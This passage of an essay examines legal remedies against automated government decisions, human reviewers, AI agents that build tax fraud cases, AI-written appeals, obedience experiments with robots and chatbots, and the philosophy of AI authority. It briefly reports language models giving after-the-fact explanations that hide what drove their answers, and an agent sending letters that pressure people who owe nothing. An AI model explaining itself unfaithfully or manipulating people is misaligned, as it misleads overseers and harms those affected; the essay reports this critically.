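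Federal agencies also have to follow a White House memo of April 2025, which gave them a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must train the people who oversee the AI, and offer those it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The memo dropped a 2024 version's requirement to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. The memo creates no rights that people can enforce in court, and it doesn't bind the states. Many states already use AI, or are considering it, for important decisions in areas such as healthcare and housing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026).

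Australia's newest rule requires only notice. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and larger companies must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with software and the personal information it uses. The rule reaches further than Article 22 because it also covers decisions made by a person when software does something substantially and directly related to the decision. But few people read privacy policies, and the woman whose payments stopped would not learn from one that software was responsible for her case.

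In Australia, a person could ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to decide their case again. The tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, and its president can report systemic problems to ministers. Such reports might have helped during Robodebt, when the government lost individual cases but continued the scheme, though ministers don't have to act on them.

| Step | EU | UK | US | Australia |
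|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software was used | For fully automated decisions; for high-risk AI from December 2027 | For significant decisions made by software alone | No general federal duty | In privacy policies, from 10 December 2026 |
| Reasons | Yes, under the GDPR or Article 86 | Yes, for appealable benefit decisions | Yes, when the government takes away a benefit | On request, for many federal decisions |
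| Evidence | A right to one's own data | A right to one's own data | The evidence used at a hearing | Freedom of information requests |
| Human review | For most fully automated decisions | For significant decisions made by software alone | At a hearing, or "when appropriate" under the memo | Through the tribunal |
| Suspension | Depends on national law | Rarely automatic | Before a hearing, for some benefits | By order of a court or tribunal |
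| Correction for everyone | Group claims in some countries | No general procedure | Class actions | Class actions |

People's legal rights are strongest when they ask for the reasons behind an automated decision or for a review of it, which cost the organisation relatively little per complaint. Their rights are weakest when they want the decision suspended while they contest it, or the same error corrected for everyone affected, because much more money is at stake.

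### Why courts struggle with opaque systems

A person who has no right of appeal, or has used it up, can ask a British court for judicial review. Sales argued in his November 2025 lecture that the methods of judicial review suit decisions that an official can explain. Judges normally ask whether the public body had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable result, not whether the result was right. The facts are therefore rarely in dispute, and the court works mostly from written statements, with few experts and little questioning of witnesses. It seldom orders the public body to hand over documents, relying instead on the body's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts and its reasoning even when they harm its case.

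When a system is opaque, the dispute is about the facts. The official who must explain the decision to the court may not know why the software gave its answer, and the company that wrote the software may want to keep its workings secret. A claimant needs technical evidence just to persuade a judge that the case is worth hearing, and normally has at most three months to bring the case. Sales called these obstacles "near-insuperable" if judges apply the ordinary procedure rigidly.

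He suggested changes that judges could mostly make themselves. The duty of candour should begin before the claim does, so that claimants can learn how a system works in time to draft their case. Courts should admit more expert evidence, let each side question the other's experts, and use confidentiality rings, which let a few named people see secret material. Courts should also be more willing to extend the time limit. If a system shows signs of a general fault, the public body should have to explain how the system works, since the claimant doesn't have that information.

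Sales was more accommodating to government about when it must give reasons. Courts distrust explanations that officials produce only after someone complains, because even an honest official may make the original reasoning look better than it was. He thought judges should be somewhat more open to later explanations of automated decisions, since requiring reasons immediately could undermine the speed that makes automation useful. He thought judges should still examine those explanations carefully.

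Relying on a system's later explanation of its decision is risky if the system is an AI agent. A fixed program will follow the same rules if someone reruns it, but a language model asked for its reasons writes a new text, which may not describe what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A court should give much more weight to records from the time of the decision than to an account the agent writes later.

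Sales also acknowledged that the Administrative Court has no formal procedure for hearing together many claims about the same algorithm. He proposed pilot cases, in which one claim settles the common question, and orders that give the public body time to fix a system without scrapping it. But he was wary of letting judges decide whether a whole system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness. The UK Supreme Court rejected such a test in 2021, partly because courts are poorly equipped to assess statistics. This makes some faults hard to challenge, because a fault that affects 3% of cases is often visible only in statistics.

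These proposals would help a charity or a large company more than the woman with the former tenant. Expert witnesses are expensive, and few people whose benefits have stopped can afford a judicial review. The proposals might still help her indirectly, because one well-funded pilot case could force the office to correct everyone's records.

### Whether human reviewers correct the software

Most of these rights depend on a human reviewer. Sales would treat human oversight as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and has considered all the relevant data. Studies of real reviewers show how much those conditions matter.

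Starting in 2014, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. The group said the reasons included lack of time, fear of criticism from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. The low rate doesn't prove that staff deferred too much, since an accurate system would also need few corrections, but a computer questionnaire is unlikely to have been right about more than 99% of people. The government later abandoned the scheme.

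Staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what happened when a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20% if it had followed the software alone, compared with 9% when staff decided.

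People may also defer to advice in general, not to machines in particular. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Each participant received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and those who received the algorithm's were no more likely to follow it. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not, perhaps because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Officials with many cases to clear by a deadline may behave differently from volunteers with only one.

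The contrast between Poland and Allegheny County suggests that reviewers catch errors when they have information the software lacks and permission to act on it. In Michigan, staff who worked from much the same data as the software still got many fraud findings wrong. Green (2022) examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems appear safe, and that agencies should have to show that their oversight works before they rely on it.

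An agency can test its human reviewers by putting cases with known errors into their queues and counting how many they catch. Airports already test security staff this way, by adding fake images of weapons to luggage scans. Publishing the catch rate would give courts and claimants better evidence than a statement that a human took part in the decision.

### Accuracy and the right to a human

Human reviewers are not always more accurate than software. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated the results if it had decided whom to release. Crime by released defendants would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These are estimates, because nobody can observe what the jailed defendants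 would have done if released. Judges also differ from one another. A 2007 study of US asylum cases found that Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and 88% with another.

Adding a person to a good system can make it worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Adding people tended to lower accuracy when the AI was more accurate than they were, but the combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate.

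Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used evidence of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) to question whether such a right makes sense. Human decisions can be as opaque and biased as a machine's, and officials can't always explain theirs. Huq proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead, meaning one from a system that its operators have tested and corrected for errors and bias. A person could then demand proof that the system works, which may be more useful than a hurried review by an official.

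Sales made the opposing case, arguing that predictions assume people will go on as before, although people can change. Someone may also present facts that the system's builders did not anticipate, and a human can make an exception. He added that people care about having another person listen to them, even if the result stays the same. Someone who has lost an income may reasonably agree, though they would probably care more about getting the right answer.

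The disagreement is partly about which task is involved. Bail decisions have a measurable outcome, so researchers can compare judges with software, but they can't measure in the same way whether it is fair to cancel someone's interest. An accuracy rate of 95% also doesn't help a person who can prove that their decision is among the 5% that are wrong. A sensible arrangement would let software correct a decision in the person's favour at once but send a proposed refusal to a human if the person objects. People who got the right answer quickly would lose nothing, and reviewers could spend their time on contested cases.

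### A fraud case that an agent builds

The IRS already uses machine-learning models to flag unusual tax returns for possible fraud. In November 2026 it was piloting an AI agent that reads the taxpayer's reply. Jim Clifford, the official in charge, told Bracken that the agent should then "summarize it, build a case, and hand it off to an employee". He said that people would always make the judgments, and gave no date for wider use.

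Even with this division of labour, the employee may see only what the agent selected. Kerry Thornhill gives an invented example in *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a note on the research website Contestability. A woman whose tax return is on hold writes back that she changed address in March and attaches her lease, a letter from her employer and a utility bill as proof. The agent reduces these to "address documents provided", and the employee doesn't lift the hold. She can't tell whether anyone saw the employer's letter, and wouldn't know to ask.

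To let her find out, the agency would need to keep:

- every page she sent, as it arrived
- the summary and case file exactly as the employee saw them
- the version of the agent and the instructions it was following
- a log of which original pages the employee opened, and for how long
- the employee's reasons, in the employee's own words

The log is the least familiar item and perhaps the most useful, because it would show whether the employee considered her evidence or only approved a summary of it. The agency could withhold its fraud detection methods to keep them from criminals, but that is no reason to hide how it handled her letter. Better still, it could send her the summary before anyone decides, so that she could point out what was missing. This would add a week or two to a case that may already have delayed her refund for months.

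Employees also need time to open the originals. Heckman reported in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026) that the IRS's headcount has hardly changed since the cuts of 2025, despite more than 4,000 new hires. Clifford put the agency's accuracy in stopping identity theft refund fraud at 99%, but that figure doesn't show how many honest taxpayers the agency also stops. If a filter wrongly held 1% of 100 million honest returns, a million people would have to prove who they were.

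### When AI writes the appeals

AI also helps people contest decisions. A chatbot can explain a notice, find the deadline and draft an appeal in minutes, which used to take a lawyer or an afternoon's work. Public bodies now report receiving more and longer submissions than they can easily handle.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for cases of AI flooding government services in 12 countries and found 84 possible ones in 11 of them. Government officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources such as news reports did in the other 26. Courts and other legal services accounted for the largest share. In 87% of cases, people seem to have used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. Cases more often involved longer or more complex submissions than a larger number of them. Some German social courts, which hear benefit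 disputes, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and a few submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The study can't show that AI caused the increases, because it included only those that someone had blamed on AI, and some began before ChatGPT appeared. However, data from US federal courts also suggest a link. According to *The New Pro Se* (2026), the share of civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after public AI tools arrived, and about 14% of their newer complaints, excluding those on standard forms, show signs of AI drafting. Many of these cases are still open, so it is too early to tell whether the plaintiffs win as often. There is also no evidence that the claims in the German cases succeed more often.

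Some of the increase in appeals is probably good. If only one refusal in eight leads to an appeal and most appeals succeed, many people have been going without money they were owed because appealing was too hard. But a tribunal that receives twice as many cases with the same staff will take longer to decide each one, and the woman waiting for her payments will wait longer while it reads someone else's 4,000 pages.

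Governments can respond by discouraging claims or by handling more of them. Fees, limits on the number of submissions and compulsory in-person appointments are quick to introduce, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to work in most cases. They found that governments had already added such obstacles in 14 cases, and that Australia had considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. But these measures mostly deter people who are poor or find official procedures difficult, who are often the people hurt most by wrong automated decisions. Governments had introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments. If governments keep adopting these tools, one agent may write an appeal that another agent reads, and the right to a human reviewer will matter more.

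Digital identity checks would let an agency limit repeat claims without charging anyone, and short structured forms would prevent overlong appeals, but both take years to build. The agency has a quicker remedy when the appeals come from a fault in its own software. If 5,000 people have lost benefits because of an error about former tenants, the agency can search its records for that error after the first few appeals succeed and restore everyone's payments, instead of reading all 5,000 appeals.

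## Whether people do obey machines

An appeal helps only people who doubt a decision and act on that doubt. Someone who assumes the software must be right will pay without appealing, and someone who thinks a machine has no right to give orders may ignore a valid notice until the deadline has passed.

Studies of how common each reaction is have measured different things. Laboratory studies count how many people carry out a boring, costly or unpleasant order. A few field studies observe what people do when a machine directs them in a public place. Surveys measure whether people think a decision is fair, which doesn't show whether they would obey it, since people often pay fines they resent.

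### Robots in the role of Milgram's experimenter

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram had a man in a lab coat tell volunteers to give another person electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but 26 of the 40 volunteers in the first published experiment continued to the highest setting.

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, replaced the shocks with a dull task. Volunteers changed the extensions of files from "jpg" to "png", in batches that grew from 10 to 50, 100 and eventually 5,000. If they wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on. For some volunteers the experimenter was a human in a lab coat, and for others it was Nao, a small humanoid robot with a childlike voice. Fewer than 30 people took part. Of those with the human, 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those with the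 robot.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, compared these results with those for other machines.

| Who gave the orders | Share who worked to the end |
|---|---|
| Human | 86% |
| Small humanoid robot | 46% |
| Disc-shaped robot | 38% |
| Computer server with lights and sounds | 50% |

The researchers found no effect of the machine's shape, although their groups were small enough to miss a fairly large one. They suggested that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the machine has. In the original study, some volunteers thought the robot was malfunctioning, and others treated a person as the real authority behind it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

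A Polish team repeated the file task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, found that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. People took 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human, according to SWPS University, where the team works. Many people therefore kept working under the robot but did so slowly, which the obedience rates don't show.

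Three members of the same team had earlier run an electric-shock experiment modelled on Milgram's. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) tested 20 people with a professor as the experimenter and 20 with a robot, and found no difference in obedience. About 90% pressed every button. Ethical rules now limit such studies to ten buttons, or 150 volts (Science in Poland), so the experiment ended well short of Milgram's 450 volts. The sample was also too small to show that robots and professors have equal authority, because if 18 out of 20 people obey, the true rate could be between about 70% and 97%.

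The results may differ because of the length of the tasks. Pressing ten buttons takes a few minutes, while the file task lasts more than an hour, and people may tire of a robot's prompts sooner than of a person's because walking out on a machine doesn't feel rude. Haring and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap even among military cadets, whose training emphasises obedience. The cadets kept searching radar images for about 28 minutes when a human coach urged them on, but for no more than about 11 minutes with a robot.

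### Rules from a language model

Most AI agents have no body and reach people through text. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of a human and an AI as the source of a rule, with 977 American adults online. Each participant started with 20 coins worth 10 cents each, lost one every second until they pressed a button, and kept the rest. The rule was to press the button only after a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds, so following it cost at least $1.20 of a possible $2.

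In one experiment, participants were given a rule that nobody enforced and that they could break without harming anyone. The researchers told half of them that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the other half that another user of the same survey website had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points.

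The study comes close to testing the duty to obey directly, because the only reason to comply was that a rule existed. But the human in the comparison was an anonymous stranger with no more right to give orders than ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show that people would treat a chatbot's rule like a police officer's, only that they treat it like a stranger's. Participants may also have been obeying the university researchers who put the rule on the screen. In an earlier study, the same team found that compliance changed little whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally or an opponent, which suggests that people respond to the rule more than to whoever made it.

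Participants paid more attention to one another. The share who said they would follow ChatGPT's rule rose from 44% if hardly anyone disapproved of breaking it to 74% if nearly everyone did. People's general attitude to AI did not predict whether they followed the rule. Those who felt closer to the rule's source, whether ChatGPT or a human, responded more strongly to what others did and thought. The researchers did not vary how close people felt, so closeness may not be the cause.

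*When Humans Obey AI* reports six studies involving 972 people in total. In the last, a chatbot running on GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a dice game. Those who had scored higher on a questionnaire about deferring to AI cheated more. High scorers also tended to think less critically when using AI and to score higher on traits such as manipulativeness and callousness. So some people may obey out of deference, and others because the instruction gives them an excuse to cheat. The study cannot show whether participants would have cheated as much if a human had told them to.

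Making an AI agent seem more human does not reliably make people obey it. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments by the researcher Scott-Sharoni in which humanlike agents influenced people less than plainly robotic ones, possibly because people expect machines to be objective. In a simulated self-driving car, participants did not consistently obey either kind.

### Robots that tell people where to go

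Emergencies seem to make people much more obedient. In a 2016 study led by Paul Robinette at Georgia Tech, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, a robot guided each of 26 participants through a building, badly for half of them. Minutes later the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the area with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot. In further tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

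The study had no group with a human guide, so it can't show whether people trust robots more than humans in a fire. When the researchers removed the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes (Computerworld, 2016). Smoke and alarms leave little time to weigh evidence, and a confident signal may be better than none. The researchers concluded that rescue robots must work perfectly or make it obvious when they are malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016).

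*Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* (2018) describes a field study that came closer to an ordinary public order. Researchers placed a large two-armed robot at a building's exit as a guard. It told people what to do, using gestures and changes in its tone of voice, although nobody had told them it had any authority. About 60% complied, and they rated the robot as less aggressive than those who ignored it did. Politeness may make people more likely to comply, or people who comply may prefer to think they weren't bullied.

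Tests of robots that direct traffic have so far shown little about obedience. In *Robots for Safer Pedestrian Crossing on Two-Lane Roads*, Flores Comeca, Masarykova and colleagues put a humanoid robot on the island in the middle of a crossing, where it raised stop signs to drivers and told pedestrians aloud when to wait and when to cross. It completed 83% of 18 runs without an error. But that figure measures the robot's performance, because the researchers had explained the system to the participants and, in two of the three types of test, told drivers to obey it. In the third type, drivers could ignore the robot, and it generally held pedestrians back until the cars had stopped.

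Trusting such a robot can be risky. In one case, the robot failed to notice a car already stopped at the crossing, treated the lane as empty and let a pedestrian walk out. Someone who trusted it might not have checked whether the driver was about to move off.

Earlier research is even more limited. In *ROBOPOL*, Bied, Arockiasamy and colleagues (2025) reviewed previous work on traffic robots and found that much of it used simulations and that one study of a robot's appearance had only two participants. The published counts for the Hangzhou robots record warnings, not how many riders obeyed them.

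The evidence on letters is better. Hallsworth and colleagues (2017) added different sentences to reminders from the British tax authority to about 100,000 people who had not paid on time. The most effective version said that nine out of ten people paid on time and that the recipient was in the small minority who had not. It raised the share who paid within 23 days by about five percentage points. This fits the coin experiment, in which people cared about what others did. An AI agent that writes its own letters could use the same sentence, which would probably work just as well on a taxpayer who owed nothing.

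### Whether people think an AI's decision is fair

When researchers ask people for their opinion of AI decisions, people are more critical than their behaviour in experiments suggests. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of many such opinion studies, reports that people in a 2020 experiment in Germany consistently regarded decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate. They were more accepting when AI supported a human decision-maker.

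In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 1,198 people each read about a tax case, a welfare case and a bail case. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI system made the decision, and which drawbacks of AI they mentioned. Emphasising efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. Trust and the feeling of control both fell when the description stressed that AI decisions were hard to understand, challenge or reverse. 49% wanted their own government to use less AI, and 19% wanted it to use more.

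These participants judged invented cases and had none of their own money at stake. A Belgian experiment in the same review of public attitudes found that more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. An explanation might also make a wrong decision seem fair enough that people don't challenge it, though the experiment didn't test this.

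The results look different when a decision affects people's own pay. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but its workers were no less motivated and did not think it less fair. They reacted less emotionally to a poor rating from the AI than from a human. The researchers warned that this could allow "silent exploitation", because anger normally helps restrain bad managers.

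In a real job, workers also have something to lose by objecting. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which draws on workers' accounts of AI at work, reports that software that assigned tasks made compliance the default and "deviation costly". Workers had fewer chances to ask questions and negotiate exceptions once AI took over part of their human managers' job. Those lower in the hierarchy often felt they were taking orders from a system they had little part in shaping. These accounts can't show how often workers obeyed orders they thought were wrong.

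### Which mistake the law should worry about

For written demands, people following invalid instructions is probably a larger danger than people ignoring valid ones. Nearly two-thirds of the people in the coin experiment gave up money to follow a rule with no purpose and no penalty, and real notices usually threaten a penalty. Robodebt also collected money from most of the people it wrongly pursued, although many had no choice. Agencies are also more likely to notice when people ignore a valid demand than when they pay an invalid one, because an unpaid debt stays on the books and staff can follow it up, whereas the account looks settled when someone pays money they don't owe.

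On the road, ignoring a valid order can kill someone within seconds. The experiments with dull tasks suggest that some people would take a robot less seriously than an officer, and people who have seen a robot make mistakes may stop listening to it. Both dangers would grow if legislatures let robots issue new orders, not just repeat existing rules.

People in an emergency, workers who fear losing shifts and people who habitually defer to AI seem most likely to follow a wrong instruction. Fraud warnings may lead cautious people to ignore genuine texts. The experiments provide little evidence about people who depend on benefits, have dementia or read the official language poorly. Suri and colleagues recruited only native English speakers who were US citizens, and all of them were used to following instructions on a website for money.

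The coin experiment also casts doubt on a popular legal remedy, requiring organisations to disclose that a message comes from AI. Participants had to correctly identify who had set the rule before they could start, yet who had set it made no difference to how many followed it. Disclosure is still useful to someone who wants to appeal, but it probably won't make many people check whether a demand is valid.

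Courts should not treat payment as a sign that someone accepted a demand. In many American states, the voluntary payment doctrine can prevent people from recovering an unlawful tax or fee if they paid it without protest. In England, the House of Lords held in *Woolwich Building Society v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1992) that someone who pays tax on an unlawful demand is entitled to the money back. The English rule suits automated demands better, since many people will pay without first asking whether they have to.

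## Whether there is a moral duty to obey an AI agent

Nearly two-thirds of the people in the coin experiment followed ChatGPT's rule, but this doesn't show that they had a duty to. A duty to obey would have to hold regardless of the instruction's content or any fear of punishment. If a tax office's AI agent told a shopkeeper to keep receipts for six years, the duty would hold even if the shopkeeper thought four years was enough and knew that nobody would ever check.

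Some theorists defend a weaker duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a duty not to interfere when a legitimate authority enforces its directives, without a duty to follow them. On this view, a driver alone on a motorway at night might do nothing wrong by speeding, but would do wrong by smashing the speed camera. Similarly, people might have a duty not to push over a traffic robot or send forged documents to an AI benefits agent, but no duty to do what either tells them.

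### Doubts about human governments

Some philosophers think that people have no general duty to obey even an elected government with human staff. Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that people must decide for themselves what is right, and so can't hand that decision to anyone else. A. John Simmons examined the usual arguments for obedience in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) and found that none of them establishes a duty for most citizens of existing states. Michael Huemer, in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), imagines a villager who locks vandals in his basement and then demands payment from his neighbours. They would call this kidnapping and extortion, and Huemer asks why a government may do much the same.

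These philosophers deny only that the state's command adds a general moral duty of its own. They still think that murder would be wrong without a law against it and that drivers should keep to the same side of the road as everyone else. If they are right, a tax office's agent can't have any authority, because the tax office has none to pass on. A company's agent might be in a stronger position, since Simmons accepts that real consent is binding, and customers sometimes freely sign contracts.

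### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz gave the best-known defence of authority. In Raz's *The Problem of Authority*, the problem is how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer is that an authority should serve the people it directs, by helping them do what they already had reason to do. Cyr, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies the theory's three theses to automated decisions:

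- The dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- The normal justification thesis: someone has authority over a person who would probably act on those reasons better by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to work out what to do alone.
- The pre-emption thesis: a directive replaces the reasons behind it, so the person should not weigh them all again.

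Raz's example was an arbitrator. Two people in a dispute ask the arbitrator to weigh the reasons on both sides, and reopening the argument after the ruling would defeat the purpose. An authority can help because it knows more than the people it directs or because it coordinates them, as when it settles who goes first at a junction.

None of the theses requires an authority to be human, so an accurate AI system could apparently satisfy all three. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić 2026) discusses further conditions that Raz set. An authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what a directive requires without weighing the reasons for it. A daily text message can meet both conditions. An agent that changes its demand whenever someone argues with it would be unlikely to meet the second, because people would have to debate the merits to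 learn what the instruction was.

### Following a better judge

Suppose a farmer wants to burn off the stubble in a field. Burning is cheap, but the fire could spread to a neighbour's barn. Each morning the fire service's AI agent sends a message telling the farmer to burn or not to burn. Over 100 days, the farmer's own judgement would be right 70 times and the agent's 90 times. If their mistakes are independent of each other, the days divide up like this:

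| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Farmer wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The farmer and the agent disagree on 34 days, and the agent is right on 27 of them. A farmer who always follows the agent is right on 90 days, one who tosses a coin whenever they disagree is right on about 80, and one who always overrules the agent is right on 70. This is the case for the pre-emption thesis, since the farmer does worse by giving his own opinion any weight in a disagreement. The argument holds even if their mistakes are not independent, because the days when only the agent is right always outnumber the days when only the farmer is right by exactly 20.

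The farmer would do better still if he could recognise the seven days when only he is right, perhaps because he can feel a gusting wind that the agent's sensors miss. If he overruled the agent on just those days, he would be right on 97 days. Raz noted that some mistakes are clear even when they are small. If someone adds a column of whole numbers and one decimal fraction and gets a whole number, anyone can see the total is wrong without redoing the sum. A duty to obey could make an exception for clear mistakes and still spare people the work of reconsidering every instruction.

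This exception is important in benefit and tax cases, because people usually know more about their own lives than an agency does. It applies to the woman whose benefits office mistook the previous tenant for her partner, even if the software is generally a better judge than she is, because she knows who lives in her flat.

Many critics reply that being right more often makes someone a good adviser, not an authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that an authority can demand compliance and hold people to account, which experts can't do just because they know more. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) examined Darwall's counterexample to the normal justification thesis and concluded that Raz's answer seems to rest on principles about what people can know. Both views have some merit in the farmer's case. He owes his neighbour care, and ignoring a much better judge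 of fire risk would be careless. But he would owe that duty to the neighbour, not to the agent or the fire service.

### When the mistakes fall mostly on one group

Suppose the agent messages 100 farmers on a single day, 80 on a plain and 20 in a valley with few weather sensors. Each farmer is right 70% of the time when deciding alone.

| | Farmers | Right if they decide alone | Right if they follow the agent |
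|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 56 | 78 |
| Valley | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 90 |

The agent is still right 90 times in 100, but the farmers in the valley do worse by following it. Raz thought that someone could have authority over one person and not another, so under his theory the agent would have authority over the farmers on the plain but not those in the valley. An agency that tested only the agent's overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that everyone should obey it.

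A similar pattern appeared in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Susienka notes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and white defendants as low-risk more often than Black ones. The program's owner rejects many of the criticisms, and the dispute is partly about how to define fairness.

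The valley farmers must also be able to find out that the agent serves them badly. Placani argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz's theory justifies people in following directives only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani treats this condition as a weakness of the theory. It is hard to meet with AI agents, because agencies seldom publish error rates, let alone separate ones for each group. A system that is right 90% of the time may therefore have no authority over people who can't find that out.

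An agent can also pass Raz's test and still be unfair. If the agent improved until it was right for 15 of the 20 valley farmers, they would do slightly better by following it, and it would pass the test for everyone. They could still complain that a public body was giving them much worse service than it gave farmers on the plain.

### Decisions people should make for themselves

Raz later added an independence condition, under which authority covers only matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Suppose a benefits office's agent chooses careers for jobseekers, and 90% of those who follow it are still in the job a year later, compared with 70% of those who choose for themselves. The agent might be worth listening to, but a career is partly worth having because the person chose it. This is even more obvious for the choice of a spouse or a religion.

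Cyr extends the point to whole societies. For some decisions, being right matters less than being "our decisions", made by responsible people who took the issue seriously. Even if an AI system could predict what voters would want after a year of careful thought, the country would still have reason to hold a referendum. Cyr adds that an issue belongs in this category because people put it there, not because of anything in the issue itself. This makes the category hard to apply, since one person may see ranking families on a waiting list for public housing as a technical exercise, while another sees it as an expression of what the community owes its members.

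Obedience can also change the people who obey. Cyr warns that automation may make them complacent and erode their skills. After ten years of following the agent, the farmer's own success rate might fall from 70% to 50%. The case for obeying the agent under the normal justification thesis would then be stronger, even though the agent had not improved. The farmer would also be worse at noticing the agent's clear mistakes.

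### The agent has no authority of its own

It may be simpler to say that an AI agent never has authority itself, and that any duty is to the institution behind it. Any duty to comply with a letter from the tax office is likewise owed to the office. Lazar (2024) takes a similar view of bots in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. He thinks that social relations with them are, so far, just relations with the people who design or deploy them.

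An agent's power is harder to trace to people. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that if people effectively control a system, they hold the power it exercises. If the system has learned its own behaviour and works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, the system itself may have power, and he thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT probably already do. But power is different from legitimate authority. A tax agent that its office no longer controlled could still freeze bank accounts, and people might have no choice but to comply, but they would have no duty to obey.

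Rabanos and Spaić are more willing to accept law without a human author. They argue that because chatbots can write legal texts without intending anything, law can probably exist without an intention behind it. One of their examples is an ordinance passed by the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil. In November 2023, a councillor revealed that ChatGPT had written it from his 49-word prompt and that the other councillors hadn't known. But the ordinance still needed the council's vote to become law.

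If the duty is to the institution, it extends only as far as the institution's authority. A person has no duty to meet a 48-hour deadline that the agent invented if the office never gave the agent the power to set one. People also have no duty to obey an agent that nobody appointed, even if it is more accurate.

People can have a moral duty to follow an AI agent that has no authority when they need to coordinate. Suppose the traffic lights fail in a storm, a delivery company's robot starts waving cars through the junction, and all the drivers follow its signals. Nobody has given the robot authority, but each driver should follow its signals because the others are doing so, and ignoring them would put people in danger. That reason would no longer apply once the lights came back on.

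### Accuracy and public acceptance

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticise much of the writing on automated decisions for confusing legitimacy with other good qualities, such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Following Lazar, they separate who may exercise a power from how and for what purpose it is used. In their example, a good investor would manage an impulsive friend's money better than the friend does, but that gives the investor no right to take it over.

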